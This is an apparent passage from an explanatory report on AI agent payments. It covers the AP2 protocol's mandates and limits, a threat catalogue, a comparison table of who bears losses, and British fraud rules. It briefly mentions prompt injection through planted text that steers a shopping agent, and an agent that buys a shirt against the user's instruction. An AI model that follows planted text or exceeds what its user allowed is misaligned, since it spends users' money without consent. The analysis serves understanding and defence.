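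Even if all the checks work, they apply only to the finished purchase. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) observes that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the system executes but doesn't constrain how the agent decides. *Beyond the Mandate* catalogues 48 threats and rates eight as high risk. The paper demonstrates all eight on its own test system, because there was no complete public deployment to test. The ratings assume no safeguards, so they don't predict how often attacks would succeed in practice.

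According to AP2's documentation, the limits bound the damage even when an attacker has influenced the agent's choice. The prepaid card offers the same protection, which works well as long as the limits are tight. Planted text might get the agent to pay $99 for shoes that cost $80 elsewhere, but it shouldn't be able to get the agent to spend $900.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

Somebody still has to bear losses within the limits. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a Fortune article from August, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop's record shows an order from her account, the agent company's record shows her instruction, and the payment service's record shows the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

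Luitel says AP2 meets some of the requirements for connecting such records. But it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence, or how anyone can retrieve it. He proposes that each request carry a reference number for the task, tied to limits the user has approved, and that the shop check those limits before it sells.

AP2's specification acknowledges most of this. It describes how mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, but leaves dispute resolution, retention and retrieval outside its scope. Its documentation says the aim is to help payment networks establish liability, for example by letting a card network compare the signed order with the customer's complaint. That division is reasonable, because a technical protocol can't overrule card contracts or consumer law. AP2 could also prevent the shirt purchase, since the user signed no mandate to buy and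 a shop that required one would have refused the order. The dispute in Luitel's example arises because the shop accepts a general permission that the user gave the agent's app weeks earlier.

The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill of July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill would not expressly require those records to connect across companies.

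| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who checks it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid card | The customer, by loading it | The card's issuer | The customer, unless the issuer or seller refunds her |
| Meow account | The account holder, through permissions and a policy | Meow | The account holder, unless contract or law shifts it |
| Agent Pay | The cardholder consents to a token with limits | Mastercard | Card rules and law decide |
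| AP2 | The user approves limits that the agent drafted | Wallet, shop, network and processor | Left to payment networks and law |

The last column is the least settled because most payment fraud rules distinguish payments the customer authorised from those she did not. An agent's purchase can fall into both categories if she authorised the agent but not the shirt. American Express addressed this in April 2026 with a liability commitment that covers purchases by agents on its network.

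British banks may also have to pay when a fraudster persuades a customer to have her agent send him money. The agent does what she asked, and because it has standing permission to pay, she isn't asked for any extra confirmation. Callsign, which would profit if banks bought more controls, argues that Britain's rules for authorised fraud would require her bank and the one that received the money to reimburse her, while the company that made the agent would pay nothing. The argument covers bank transfers but not card purchases. If Callsign is right, banks have a reason to demand spending limits and confirmations for agents. The agent's maker could most easily build them in but has much less reason to do so.
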